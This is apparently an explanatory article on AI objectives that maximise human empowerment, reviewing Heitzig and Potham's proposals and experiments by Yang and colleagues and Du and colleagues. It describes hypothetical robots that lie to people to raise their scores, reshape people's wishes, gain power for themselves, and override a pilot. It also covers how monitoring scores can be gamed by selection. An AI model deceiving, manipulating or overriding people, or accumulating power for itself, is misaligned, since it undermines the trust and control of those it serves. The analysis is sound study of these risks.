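The rates depend on how the researchers built the layouts. Their program places boxes next to the user and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user starts out needing help and the bystander starts with a route that could be blocked. The experiments show that this kind of harm arises easily without any intention to cause it, but they don't show how common or serious it would be in an office or a hospital.

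To address this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 further layouts, where a person had to collect a key before reaching the goal. The original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, the bystander had more empowerment with the new assistant than with the original, and in the rest there was no significant difference. With the new assistant, the user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more.

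A plain sum does not protect anyone's last remaining choice, since 2 extra bits for the user outweigh the loss of the bystander's only bit. Heitzig and Potham's rule would protect the bystander more, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

### Lies that help people

A robot can also increase people's power by deceiving them. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each has one goal. The table gives their chances of success.

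| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If each person correctly predicts what the other will do, one defects and the other cooperates. If the robot instead convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate, because cooperating appears to offer a 1/3 chance of success and defecting only 1/6. Each then succeeds with probability 3/4. With an exponent of 2 and κ = 1, their combined score rises from −3.32 to −1.83 bits. Their average chance of success also rises, from 2/3 to 3/4, so the gain isn't just a quirk of the formula.

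Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the deception. But their example ends after one choice, so it leaves out what happens when the two people compare notes and stop trusting the robot. They propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts they will do. This would also reward the robot for sharing its predictions. They have not tested the penalty, which would have to be large enough to outweigh what the robot gains by lying.

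### Changing the person instead of the world

Individual power depends on how well a person pursues her goals, so a robot can raise it by changing her. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot has an incentive to make people more rational. It could do this by letting her sleep or teaching her what the buttons do. Under the formula, a drug that makes her coldly efficient counts just as much. A habit that gets in the way of possible goals also counts as an obstacle, even if she would be ashamed to lose it.

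The score doesn't protect her actual wishes either. It counts all goals in the family equally, so it stays the same if the robot persuades her to want something else without changing her ability to reach each goal. Mitelut and colleagues worry about this kind of change. A robot that maximises individual power gains nothing from simplifying her wishes, unlike an assistant that serves them, but its score also doesn't fall if its other actions change them as a side effect.

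The robot may also gain power for itself. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, it opens a series of boxes full of switches. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot hands over those switches, keeps the rest, and moves on, because handing over switches people can't use would only delay the next box. People gain power with every box, but the robot gains more. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power grows too. It becomes a problem if the robot later breaks down or turns out to have a flawed objective.

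### People who want fewer options

People often deliberately give up options. Someone who buys a good meal has less money afterwards, and an environmentalist who chains herself to a tree cannot go anywhere. A robot that maximised their capacity would have a reason to prevent both. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues saw a simple version of this conflict in a simulated lunar lander. They trained a co-pilot partly to increase the pilot's empowerment. When they gave this aim too much weight, the co-pilot tended to override the pilot and hover instead of landing.

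The co-pilot may have failed to land because it planned only a short way ahead. A lander that hovers will eventually run out of fuel and crash, so a system that planned further ahead would land. But planning further ahead makes the problem with money worse, because savings keep their owner's options open for years and a meal does not. No single time horizon suits both cases. A designer could use capacity for long-term decisions and the person's known wishes for short-term ones, but would then have to decide which decisions count as long-term and how to learn the person's wishes.

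The conflict is sharpest when a choice is permanent. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts a person into an irreversible coma. The pill gives her one more option, but taking it removes almost all the others. If she can otherwise attain 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. Many people would approve of that, but by the same reasoning the robot would offer the option of entering a strict monastery or giving away a fortune only to people who are very unlikely to use it.

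### Repairs

Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximise the score fully, in case the score misses something important about power, so their robot uses soft maximisation, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. An action's probability is proportional to 2<sup>β*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the long-term power the action leads to, in bits, and β is now the robot's own degree of maximisation. With β = 5, the setting in the gridworld, an action that is 1 bit better than another is 32 times as likely.

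Soft maximisation limits how hard the robot pursues a flawed score, but the actions that exploit the flaw remain the most likely. It also makes the robot less reliable. If there is one good action and 1,000 others that are each 1 bit worse, the robot picks the good one only 3% of the time. Heitzig and Potham note that there is even some small probability that a softly maximising robot would press a switch that destroys the world. They suggest it could plan as if it were error-prone and then act more carefully than it had planned. The gridworld experiment used soft maximisation, but they don't report how the robot behaved with other final values of β, so the experiment doesn't show whether softness makes the robot safer.

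Heitzig and Potham also propose giving the robot a model of the world that includes a small chance, at each step, that the robot stops working or starts to minimise people's power. The robot would then have a reason not to let people become dependent on it. Another proposal uses the score as a constraint, so the robot would serve its user's wishes only through actions that keep people's expected long-term power from falling below its present level. The user could still buy the meal, as long as the robot finds a way to keep total power from falling. Both proposals exist only as formulas in the paper.

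A more cautious use of a capacity score is to monitor a system that pursues some other objective. The system then has no direct incentive to distort the score, which is why Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend their floor from interaction logs only for monitoring. But developers can still optimise for the score by using it to choose between systems. If they build 1,000 versions of an assistant and release the one with the highest score, they apply about 10 bits of optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense, even though no version was trained on the score. The winner may be the version that helps people most, or one whose faults the score misses. Developers can guard against this by keeping a second measure out of the selection, such as success rates among volunteers with randomly assigned goals, and checking whether the winner also does well on it.
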